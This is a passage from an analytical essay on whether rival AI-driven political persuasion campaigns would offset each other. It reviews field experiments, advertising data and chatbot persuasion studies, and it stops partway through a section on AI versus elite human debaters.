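# Do rival AI persuasion campaigns cancel out? What research on campaign effects shows

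## What it means for rival campaigns to cancel out

Political scientists who study campaign effects measure how much advertisements, mailers, phone calls and home visits change the way people vote. Their best-known finding is that these hardly change votes at all in US general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments, which are randomized trials inside real campaigns, and estimated an average persuasive effect of zero. A persuasive effect is the difference in support for a candidate, in percentage points, between people who got a message and comparable people who did not. The view that campaign messages change very few people's choice of candidate is called minimal effects.

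The subject matters more now that chatbots arguing in text change more minds in experiments than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, as *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) recounts. Many researchers are still not alarmed about elections. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that observers have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes, partly because of the Kalla and Broockman result. If decades of professional campaigning barely moved votes, they see little reason to expect AI campaigning to do much better.

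Another argument for calm is that AI persuaders work, but both sides will have them, so each will undo the other's gains. Two opposing campaigns offset each other when they move opinion by equal amounts in opposite directions, leaving the total unchanged. People often conflate this argument with the claim that messages move nobody, but the two are hard to reconcile. Campaigns can only offset each other if messages do move people, so this reason for calm holds only while the campaigns stay balanced.

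### Four explanations of a flat result

If two campaigns spend heavily and the vote comes out as it would have without them, the simplest explanation is that their messages persuaded nobody. Most voters in a general election can decide how to vote from the party label alone, which is known as the partisan cue. Kalla and Broockman add that fewer and fewer Americans hold views that pull them away from their own party. A Democrat who reads a mailer about the Democratic candidate's health policy learns one more reason to vote the way she already planned to.

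The messages may also have worked at first and then worn off, which researchers call decay. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched television advertising to surveys from the 2000 presidential race and estimated that an advertisement lost half its persuasive effect in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days. They suggest that most people form an opinion from whatever they can recall when asked, so a message stops affecting their opinion once they forget it. A minority judge a message when they receive it and remember that judgment, so the change in their opinion can last after they forget the message. Hill and colleagues also found that short-lived effects still influenced votes when the advertisements ran close enough to election day, and they argue that a continuous flow of messages can sustain an effect.

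A third possibility is that voters had already heard the campaigns' arguments. By the last weeks of a campaign, the news media have reported most of what a mailer could say, and people have retained as much of it as they care to. Kalla and Broockman favour this explanation. They distinguish it from a cruder one, saturation, in which the hundredth mailer does nothing although the first ninety-nine did something. Under saturation, the marginal effect (the effect of one more contact, with the rest of the campaign unchanged) would be zero even though the campaign as a whole mattered a good deal. They argue against saturation by pointing out that most voters in their own canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit to the door. This rules out too many visits as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence against saturation by other kinds of campaigning, since a voter nobody has visited may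 still have watched two months of advertisements.

The remaining explanation is offsetting, in which both campaigns' messages work equally well and their effects last. About as many voters move one way as the other, so the total can stay flat even when many people change their minds.

All four produce the same election result, but they differ in what a randomized trial would show and in what would happen if one campaign stopped.

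| Explanation | Gap between voters who got the message and voters who did not | If one side stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Messages move nobody | None at any time | No change |
| Decay | Present soon after the message, gone by election day | No change, unless it stopped in the last days |
| Voters have heard it all | Present early in the campaign or on obscure subjects, absent late | Little change while the news media carry the same information |
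| Offsetting | Present, and still there on election day | The other side gains |

### The old objection to minimal effects

The idea of minimal effects is older than television campaigning. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign and published the results in *The People's Choice* (1944). Berelson and Lazarsfeld returned to the subject with William McPhee in *Voting* (1954). Joseph Klapper reviewed the research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and argued that exposure to the mass media rarely changes opinions significantly. On this reading, campaigns mostly activated loyalties that voters already had. In *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, Iyengar and Simon (2000) call this view the law of minimal consequences and grant it some validity, as long as persuasion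 is the only effect counted.

Klapper's book changed how researchers viewed the media's power. Krugman, in *The Impact of Television Advertising*, recalled that after the First World War people had assumed that exposure equaled persuasion, and gave Klapper much of the credit for the belief that the media's powers are limited. But Bennett and Iyengar (2008) repeat a complaint from the 1970s that the data in the classic studies only partly supported the minimal-effects interpretation. Larry Bartels suggested in *Messages Received* (1993) that media effects may be "more fugitive than minimal", meaning that they exist but were hard to detect with the instruments researchers had.

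Offsetting was one reason the early studies could miss a campaign's effect. They observed real campaigns, where an advertisement seldom goes unanswered. If the Republicans buy a week of radio time and the Democrats reply with a week of their own, a researcher who interviews voters before and after will find the average unchanged, even if both sets of ads swayed voters. Critics therefore said that the early studies had mistaken effects that canceled out for no effect at all. By 2015 reviewers were writing that the thesis that campaigns have minimal effects had not survived.

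The same difficulty arises in inferring the effect of AI from an election result. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported Republican strategists as saying that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. Tadepalli argues that because Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, they should have beaten their polls if those advertisements changed minds late in the race. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Spending was clearly too lopsided for two AI campaigns to have offset each other, but Democrats also campaigned by other means, and a vote total reflects everything that happened. The returns are equally consistent with AI advertisements that had no effect and with AI advertisements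 that gained Republicans a point in a bad year.

### What randomizing voters can settle

Kalla and Broockman answer the old objection by pointing to how experiments are designed. In a canvassing experiment, a coin toss could decide whether each voter on a list gets a visit. The opposing campaign may notice the canvassing and respond as strongly as it can, but it doesn't know which voters were assigned a visit, so its response reaches visited and unvisited voters alike.

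Let *s* be the support a candidate would have with no campaigning, *a* the effect of the canvasser's visit and *b* the effect of the opponent's reply. Support is *s* + *a* − *b* among the visited voters and *s* − *b* among the others. The difference is *a*, because the reply affects both groups equally. If campaigns looked weak because they offset each other, *a* would be clearly above zero in trials of this kind. Close to general elections it is about zero on average, and Kalla and Broockman conclude that a fairly strong version of minimal effects may hold because campaign messages "have no average effects at all".

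This is a good reply, and for mail, phone calls and canvassing it seems to me*—*

on the design alone*—*decisive. It covers television less well. Kalla and Broockman describe the studies as individually randomized, but their collection also includes trials that assigned whole precincts and a few studies of broadcast advertising. An opponent can see which cities are getting a rival's advertisements and can answer there and nowhere else.

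A deeper limit is that the trial measures *a* only in the presence of *b*, so what *a* would be without *b* remains unknown. Economists call an effect measured this way a partial equilibrium effect, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that this is what they measure. Both groups of voters live among the same rival messages, and those messages may change what a visit can achieve. Political psychologists have found that an argument that works on people who hear it alone often loses most or all of its force on people who also hear the other side. So Kalla and Broockman have ruled out subtraction, where two working messages add up to nothing, but not weakening, where each message works less well because the other exists. Their own theory relies on weakening, since it holds that persuasion fails when voters have a partisan cue and competing arguments in front of them.

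There is evidence that competition alone does not make rival campaigns cancel out. Campaign messages change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no partisan cue, and most of the contests studied were competitive. But a contest counted as competitive if an outside observer would have thought the outcome uncertain, whether or not voters heard equal amounts from both sides. The comparison is therefore better evidence about party labels than about rival messages.

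Most of the trials measure the effect of one contact, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. They suggest that a party could test this by randomly choosing which districts get which strategy. This would measure the combined effect, but it would also let the opponent respond, because a whole district's campaign is hard to hide.

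### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, divides opinion change into two steps: reception, in which a person encounters and understands a message, and acceptance, in which the person comes to agree with it. A message can fail at either step, so the chance that it changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Zaller (2012) later traced this model to studies at least a decade older than the 1992 book that made it famous.

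People who are more likely to hear a message tend to be less likely to accept it. Under Zaller's reception axiom, reproduced in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. Under his resistance axiom, set out in Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. People who follow politics closely therefore hear nearly everything and reject what comes from the side they oppose. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but the messages rarely reach them.

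Zaller's 1991 paper extends this to two opposing flows of messages whose relative intensity changes over time. To see why intensity matters, suppose side A's message reaches 40% of inattentive voters and side B's reaches 20%, independently of each other. Then 32% hear only A, 12% hear only B, 8% hear both and 48% hear neither. Few of these voters hear the balanced debate that would weaken both messages. Most who hear anything hear only one side, and nearly three in four of those hear A.

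Simon and Altay argue that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is reception, because content has no effect unless people see it and attention is scarce. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise accepts that chatbots persuade in experiments and calls persuasiveness the easy part. The point is sound, but the canvassing trials do not support it. In those trials, canvassers talked to voters at the door, so reception was close to certain, but the persuasive effect near election day was still about zero because voters did not accept the message. AI experiments also secure reception, by paying people to take part, but in those experiments acceptance increases. Scarce attention may well keep AI persuasion small in practice, but that is a different reason from the one Kalla and Broockman found.

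### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Reception, acceptance and decay fit into one line of arithmetic:

**Net shift = (reach × effect × share that lasts) for side A − (reach × effect × share that lasts) for side B**

Reach is the proportion of voters who receive the message. Effect is the average change in support among those voters, in percentage points. The last term is the proportion of that change that remains on election day.

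The following numbers are made up for illustration. If campaigns A and B each reach 80% of voters, move them by 5 points on average in opposite directions, and keep half of that effect until the vote, each shifts the vote by 0.8 × 5 × 0.5 = 2 points, and the net shift is zero. If A is 10% stronger, say because it reaches 88% of voters, it shifts the vote by 2.2 points and gains a net 0.2 points of vote share, but few races are close enough for that to change the result.

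Suppose a new tool then multiplies both sides' effects by five, so that A moves 11 points and B moves 10. A's relative edge is still 10%, but its net gain is now a full point, which widens its lead over B by two. In general, the net shift equals the relative edge times the weaker side's effect, so giving both sides a stronger tool increases the net shift even though the relative edge stays the same.

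Small advantages also compound. If A is 10% better than B in reach, in effect and in the share of the effect that lasts, its total is 33% larger than B's. The gain is about 0.7 points before the new tool and 3.3 points after it.

Stronger persuasion tools have different consequences depending on whether campaigns have no effect or have effects that offset each other. If the persuasive effect is truly zero, multiplying it by five still gives zero, and a campaign gains nothing by being 10% better at persuasion. If the effects are real but have been offsetting each other, a stronger tool makes any imbalance between the two sides shift more votes. The formula treats the campaigns as independent, though rival messages may weaken each other, and it has no ceiling, though a campaign can run out of persuadable voters. Both factors would shrink the gain from a multiplier of five, perhaps by a lot,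 but neither would bring the net shift back to zero unless it reduced the stronger side's effect more than the weaker side's.

To cancel out, rival campaigns need similar reach, skill and timing. Reach depends partly on money and access to AI models. Skill matters because a better-tested argument or a more persuasive model has a larger effect on each person reached. Timing matters because effects fade. With the four-day half-life that Hill and colleagues estimated, a 2-point effect from eight days before the vote shrinks to about half a point by election day. An equally persuasive opposing message that reaches people as they go to vote would therefore give its side a net gain of about 1.5 points.

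The last condition is that the campaigns reach similar audiences. Two campaigns can move equal numbers of people nationally and still not cancel out, if one does so in the states that decide the presidency and the other does so elsewhere. Equal numbers are possible in principle because either side can move the other's voters. In survey experiments, people of different politics tend to shift in the same direction when they get the same information. But if a campaign reaches only people who never hear its opponent, nothing offsets its effect on them, whatever the national totals are.

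## Field experiments and advertising data from real campaigns

Most of what political scientists know about persuasion in general elections comes from campaigns that agreed to leave a random group of voters out of their outreach. Kalla and Broockman gathered 40 such trials and wrote to researchers and mailing lists to look for unpublished ones. They added nine studies of their own with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers door to door.

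Canvassing is hard to test because few people answer the door. Kalla and Broockman write in *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact* that canvassers reached about a fifth of the voters in one 2008 trial. To estimate the effect on people who had a conversation, a researcher must multiply the average effect across the whole list by five, which also multiplies the statistical error by five. Comparing only the people who answered with everyone in the control group would be worse, since people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't.

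Working America got around this with a placebo conversation. It first recruited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions, many not about politics, so that participants would be less likely to connect the survey with the visit. Canvassers then visited both groups and opened with the same words. The script branched into the persuasive message or a placebo only after the right voter had come to the door. The persuasive version asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it. Follow-up surveys went only to people canvassers had reached, so both groups consisted of people who answer the door. Kalla and Broockman calculate that these studies increased the evidence on personal contact in general elections about tenfold.

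### Contact in the last two months

When campaigns in the earlier trials contacted voters within two months of a general election, support rose by 0.13 percentage points on average, or about 1 voter in 800. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.29 to 0.55 points. The upper end is equivalent to about 1 voter in 175.

The precision of this average depends heavily on one trial. Weighting each of the 29 estimates by its precision reproduces the published figure and gives about 72% of the weight to a single mail experiment from a 2004 study by Alan Gerber, so "1 in 800" is mostly a finding about mail. Without that experiment, the others average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The effect is still tiny and compatible with zero.

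Conversations with voters also appear to have little average effect close to a general election. In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, the average effect near the 2016 election was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of one point. Pooling all the studies of personal contact gives 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. So if two canvassing operations are offsetting each other late in a general election, each is probably moving the voters it talks to by less than two points.

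Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016.

### Party labels

The Philadelphia result fits the wider contrast between general elections and contests without a partisan cue.

| Contest and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
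|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Ballot measures provide the strongest evidence of persuasion, although 12 of the 23 estimates come from one study of mail. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as significant too, but the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero. Individual estimates for primaries range from 0.4 points for automated calls to 42 points for in-person visits from the candidate, and the larger ones are very imprecise.

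A 2016 field experiment in North Carolina covered races with and without party labels. Canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left flyers about two other races. The conversations had no detectable effect on either partisan race, but the flyer for the nonpartisan state Supreme Court race raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 9 points. Some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey, so the effect on actual votes was probably smaller.

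### Early effects that disappear

Campaigns can persuade people in a partisan race if they start early, but the gains tend not to last. Kalla and Broockman found four trials that followed an early effect towards election day:

- Mailers for state legislative candidates raised support by 3.0 points.
- Television advertising in Texas raised it by 5.4 points.
- Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race raised it by 5.9 points.
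- Canvassing in a 2015 legislative race in Washington state raised it by 5.8 points.

By the later survey, the first three effects were all within a point of zero, and the fourth had fallen to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the first three races, the same kind of contact close to the election had no detectable effect. Those late estimates are imprecise, though, and only in Ohio is the early effect clearly larger than the late one.

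Forgetting alone can't easily explain why a repeat visit failed, because a reminder should work on someone who has forgotten. The failure makes more sense if both groups had heard the same things from the news media by October.

In the Texas trial, the effect vanished so quickly that forgetting seems the more likely explanation. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Governor Rick Perry early in the 2006 race. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the researchers randomized when the ads started in 18 of 20 media markets and how much television time each market got, and they surveyed voters every day. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television ads aired, but the effect on opinion the following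 week was −0.17 points.

Because this trial randomized whole markets, a rival could have seen where Perry was advertising and responded there. J-PAL doesn't mention a response, though there may have been one. It is unlikely to explain why the effect disappeared, however, because the advertisements ran in January, before the March primaries had chosen the nominees. To erase the effect, a rival would have had to buy airtime in the right markets within days and match Perry's gain almost exactly. A statewide response would have reduced Perry's support everywhere and left the difference between markets in place.

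The Ohio canvassing trial gives stronger evidence that effects can disappear without a targeted reply, because it randomized households rather than markets.

Kalla and Broockman found even faster decay when they randomized television advertising among 31,404 voters, in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021). Each voter got three weeks of interest-group advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The researchers surveyed some voters while the advertisements were running, some a day after they stopped and some three days after. Three of the four advertisements had minimal effects on opinion, and the fourth's effects decayed within a day. The trial ended months before presidential advertising about immigration became common, and many participants lived outside the battleground states, so heavy opposing advertising is unlikely to explain these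 results. Voters also remembered the advertisements, and even a fact from one of them, so the results weren't due to voters failing to take them in.

Hill and colleagues based their estimate of slower decay in the 2000 presidential race on about 12,000 interviews rather than a randomized trial. An advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect per viewing as one shown during the previous six weeks. The four-day half-life is uncertain, since fitting different forgetting curves to the same data gives values from 2 to 11 days. A small part of the effect lasted at least six weeks.

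Hill and colleagues simulated a candidate who runs twice as many advertisements as the opponent for six weeks. By election day, the lead adds 2.9 points in a presidential race and 2.6 points in races for lower offices. They also estimate that George W. Bush gained 0.64 points in battleground markets from a smaller lead in the last week of the 2000 campaign, when people saw 25 of his advertisements per day on average and 20 of Al Gore's. But leads are unusual where advertising is heaviest, because those races are the most competitive, and there "most advertising simply cancels out other advertising".

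### Elections in which one side advertised more

That remark is about campaigns offsetting each other, so testing it requires elections in which one side advertised more than the other. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) collected data on more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. For each county, they subtracted the number of Republican advertisements in the last two months from the number of Democratic ones, then compared this lead with the Democratic share of the two-party vote.

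Campaigns may buy more advertising where they already expect to do well, which would make advertising look more effective than it is. One of the study's two designs therefore compares neighboring counties in the same state that lie in different media markets. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural and voted alike in 2012, but Indiana gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown and Altoona. The researchers also tested whether future advertising leads were associated with current votes, which would have suggested a hidden difference between counties, and generally found no association.

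| Office | Gain from a 100-advertisement lead, all counties (points) | Same, border counties (points) | Average Democratic lead, all counties (advertisements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 | 408 |
| Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 | 121 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 | −8 |
| House | 0.091 | 0.084 | 75 |
| Attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 | 11 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 | 11 |

This is the closest real elections come to testing whether rival campaigns offset each other. The vote shifts towards whichever side runs more advertisements, which would not happen if advertisements had no effect. The shift appears to come from persuasion, since in the border counties an advertising lead had no detectable effect on which party's voters turned out.

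In the governors' races, the two parties' advertising nearly cancelled out in the average border county, where each party aired between 1,590 and 1,680 advertisements. At 0.055 points per hundred advertisements, each side's advertising was worth about 0.9 points, but the difference was worth less than 0.05. If one party had gone off the air, the other would have gained nearly a point, assuming that the effect stays proportional to the lead. Sides and colleagues find that it roughly does, with diminishing returns only at very high volumes.

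The two sides typically match each other's advertising overall, but one side can still have a large lead in particular places. In governors' races, one side commonly led by around 1,150 advertisements, a lead worth about 0.6 points.

A weakness of the test is that it uses only the difference in the amount of advertising between the parties, so it treats a Democratic and a Republican advertisement as equally persuasive. It can show that the side with more advertising gains, but not whether one side gains by having better advertisements.

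These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to. A presidential candidate's advertising in an average border county had an effect of only 0.2 or 0.3 points, far too small for a typical field experiment to detect. The two trials of late television advertising in Kalla and Broockman's collection have intervals about 3.5 and 7 points wide. Kalla and Broockman's best guess of zero for television is therefore compatible with effects large enough to decide a very close race.

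Party labels don't fully explain the estimates for lower offices. Candidates for state treasurer also run as Democrats and Republicans, yet an advertisement in their races shifts a share of the vote more than ten times as large as one in a presidential race does. How much voters already know about the candidates must also matter. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47% of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. Kalla and Broockman's theory allows for this, since party labels are only part of it.

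Findings on the timing of advertisements conflict. Sides and colleagues find that summer advertisements had no effect on the result, but that September advertisements mattered about as much as October ones. If an advertisement's effect halves every few days, the September advertisements should have had almost no effect left by election day. Hill and colleagues found that some of the effect lasted in the presidential race, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but they found no lasting effect in races for lower offices.

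Campaigns also get less for their money when the effects of advertising fade before election day. J-PAL estimates that the Texas advertising cost less than $5 per vote gained, but the gain disappeared within a week or two. Counting only votes that appeared in the election result, Sides and colleagues estimate a cost of about $125 per vote in governors' races, $200 in Senate races and $365 in presidential races.

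### Persuadable voters

A few campaigns have persuaded voters shortly before a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then sent mail only to those who shared its position. Many of them wrongly believed that the Republican senator shared it too. The mail shifted support by 3.9 points. The method is hard to copy because most voters don't answer surveys.

Working America used early experiments to find responsive voters. In North Carolina, its flyers attacked the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the Democrat and white voters moved away, so the organization dropped many white voters from its lists. A campaign's effects can thus cancel out even without an opponent, if its message wins some voters and loses others. An average effect near zero can hide such opposing shifts,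 although Kalla and Broockman found no consistent pattern when they looked for persuadable groups across their trials.

In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state's presidential race, targeting based on experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The evidence that such gains lasted comes from a non-randomized comparison of opinion changes among contacted and uncontacted voters, and they warn that such results could be flukes. If the gains are real, they favor organizations that can afford large early experiments. Campaigns now also use experiments to test advertisements, and *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, analyzes an archive of 146 such tests.

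### Digital advertising and whole campaigns

Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that they have little evidence on digital advertising. Their collection includes two late trials on Facebook, with estimated effects of 0.0 and 1.1 points, each uncertain by at least four points either way. The candidates in both trials had little or no party support and lost by 20 points or more, so the trials provide little evidence about well-funded campaigns.

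Trials of one contact also don't measure the effect of a whole campaign. Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn, in *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*, used a large field experiment to study how the parts of a campaign work together. Kalla and Broockman took seven separate estimates from it, covering television, radio, mail and several kinds of online advertising. These range from −2.4 to 3.0 points, and none is distinguishable from zero. Aggarwal et al. (2023) came closer to the experiment needed to answer the question by randomizing exposure to an entire $8.9 million digital campaign, but they measured turnout rather than vote choice.

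## Survey experiments with opposing messages and AI persuaders

Researchers who run field experiments rarely know what else a voter has heard. In a survey experiment, they choose the messages, show them to randomly selected participants and ask everyone's opinion soon afterwards. This lets them study how people respond to an argument from the other side, and what happens when the same people hear both.

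### Parallel updating

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people of different politics who receive the same information change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. This pattern, called parallel updating, leaves the parties about as far apart as before. Coppock describes the effects as small, typically about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation for an op-ed or a video advertisement. About a third to a half of the effect remains ten days later.

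The claim that everyone moves by the same amount is literally false, as Coppock admits, because a large enough experiment can detect even trivial differences between groups. He argues that these differences seldom matter politically and that information doesn't backfire. Backfire means that a message moves some people towards its conclusion and others away from it. None of the experiments in his draft showed this, and in the published version Coppock (2022) calls backfire "rare to nonexistent". He thinks people often mistake anger for backfire. A progressive who argues with her uncle about immigration at Thanksgiving may like him far less afterwards and still be slightly more willing to spend money on border security.

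If backfire were common, campaigns would often undo their own work, as Working America's flyers in North Carolina partly did. Coppock's results make backfire unlikely for plain arguments about policy. They are weaker evidence about such flyers, because he mostly sets aside group cues, signals about what kind of people support a position.

One of his examples is *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018). The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and offered them a dollar per survey. Each person read either one of five published libertarian op-eds or nothing. In one op-ed, Senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax, and in another the author defended Wall Street. Everyone then answered questions about all five subjects, and the researchers invited them to answer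 again after 10 and 30 days without showing them the op-ed a second time. A parallel experiment covered 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals.

The op-eds moved opinion by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Among the online workers, the effects ranged from 0.4 points for an op-ed on climate change to 0.9 for the one on Wall Street. The op-eds hardly changed opinions on subjects they didn't discuss, which suggests that people were responding to the arguments. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it shrank no further by day 30. Coppock and his co-authors suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that wears off, and also teaches readers something, which lasts longer. By contrast, television advertising in the Texas trial lost its effect within about a week.

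These effects are unusually large. A later list of corrections, *Errata*, puts the average among the online workers at 0.52 standard deviations, about five times what Coppock considers typical. Republicans shifted by 0.88 points on average and Democrats by 0.58, a statistically significant difference. But both moved in the libertarian direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans harden their views when they meet an argument from the other side.

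### Who hears which side

The consequences of parallel updating depend on who receives each message. Suppose two parties of equal size rate a policy at 70 and 30 out of 100. Side A's message raises anyone's rating by 5 points, and side B's lowers it by 5.

| Who receives the messages | Side A's supporters | Side B's supporters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
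| Everyone hears both | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Each side reaches only its own supporters | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Each side reaches only the other's supporters | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| A reaches everyone, B only its own supporters | 75 | 30 | 52.5 | 45 |

The average stays at 50 in the first four cases, even though the parties move apart in one and closer together in another. So rival campaigns can offset each other on average while polarizing the public. That wouldn't necessarily change an election, since people who already support a party mostly vote for it anyway. In the last case, side A gains even though its message is no better than B's, because B's supporters hear both sides and A's supporters hear only one.

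Five political scientists discussed the same problem in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online exchange that Coppock convened but did not join. Diana Mutz asked how people who always move in parallel could ever reach a consensus. Andrew Little answered that consensus could be even harder to reach, because the book generally studies people who see the same information, and people who see different information might grow further apart.

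John Sides, who led the study of television advertising in 4,500 races, was more skeptical of the experiments. He pointed to polls showing that the parties have moved apart on many issues, and noted that survey experiments force people to take in information they might otherwise never see. He and Eunji Kim also doubted that many real political messages come without group cues. Little saw no major contradiction, since partisans who respond to information in the same way could still diverge if they get different information.

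Little's answer is consistent with the arithmetic above, but in giving it Little concedes a lot to Sides. If exposure explains why opinions diverge outside the laboratory, it also determines whether campaigns cancel out, and researchers fix exposure in advance in survey experiments.

### Arguments of unequal strength

The table assumes that both messages are equally persuasive. Dennis Chong and James Druckman dropped that assumption in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which tested competing frames, meaning messages that stress different considerations on the same question. One experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth. Supporters could stress preserving open space, for instance, and opponents could stress the economic cost. Chong and Druckman first asked other people to rate the arguments' strength, then gave participants different combinations of strong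 and weak ones.

Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong frame generally had more influence, and repeating the weak one did little to increase its effect. This evidence suggests that a campaign can't make up for a poor argument by sending more messages.

When Chong and Druckman let days or weeks pass between competing messages in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message when they received it were more likely to stick with it.

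### AI persuaders on candidates and policies

AI persuaders could strengthen the arguments on both sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for presidential candidates. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, more than 2,000 US adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with an AI that argued for one of them. The conversations moved their ratings a couple of points towards the AI's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris.

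The effects were much larger in other contests. Smithsonian magazine reports an average of 10 points for candidates in Canada and Poland, and roughly 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. The difference between the presidential race and the ballot measure resembles the pattern in field experiments, where messages work better without a partisan cue. But Canadian and Polish candidates have party labels too, so labels can't fully explain the difference. Americans had probably also heard more about Harris and Trump, and had firmer views of them.

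A shift of a couple of points is compatible with minimal effects in US presidential races. If around 40% of the shift lasted a month, as it did in an AI experiment on British policy questions, less than a point would remain. The field trials of personal contact are too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. The shift is also measured on a 100-point rating scale, not in votes, and someone who moves from 20 to 22 will almost certainly vote as before.

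On policy questions, AI persuaders also persuade more people than conventional advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which nearly 13,000 paid participants were randomly assigned to different forms of persuasion. On one question, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, chatbots raised the share in favor by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30-to-60-second video in the style of a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, so part of their advantage may come from having more time to make the case.

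Joshua Kalla is also one of the two researchers who found that campaign contact has no average effect in general elections. The two results are compatible because the video's 13.5-point effect was measured among people who watched an advertisement about a policy, with no candidate or party to choose, and answered a question straight afterwards.

In a second experiment that November, Chen and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4 again, along with three newer models. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view, whether the participant supported or opposed the policy. The policies were in-state tuition and a $15 minimum wage.

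| Model | Effect towards the liberal position (points) | Effect towards the conservative position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

If these differences carried over to a campaign, the liberal side would gain even if both sides used the same model to reach equal numbers of opponents. But the side a chatbot took depended on the participant's own view, so the researchers couldn't randomize it. The conservatives who sign up for paid surveys may be easier to persuade than other conservatives, or the liberal position may have had better arguments on these two policies. Researchers would need to test more issues and a different sample to tell whether the models themselves favor one side.

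A model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when told simply to persuade, but by 11.0 points when told to rely on information, though that second instruction appeared to help Claude and Grok. Rival campaigns using the same model could therefore get quite different results if they instructed it differently.

### Champion debaters and the volume of claims

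*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit, 56 elite debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. British participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

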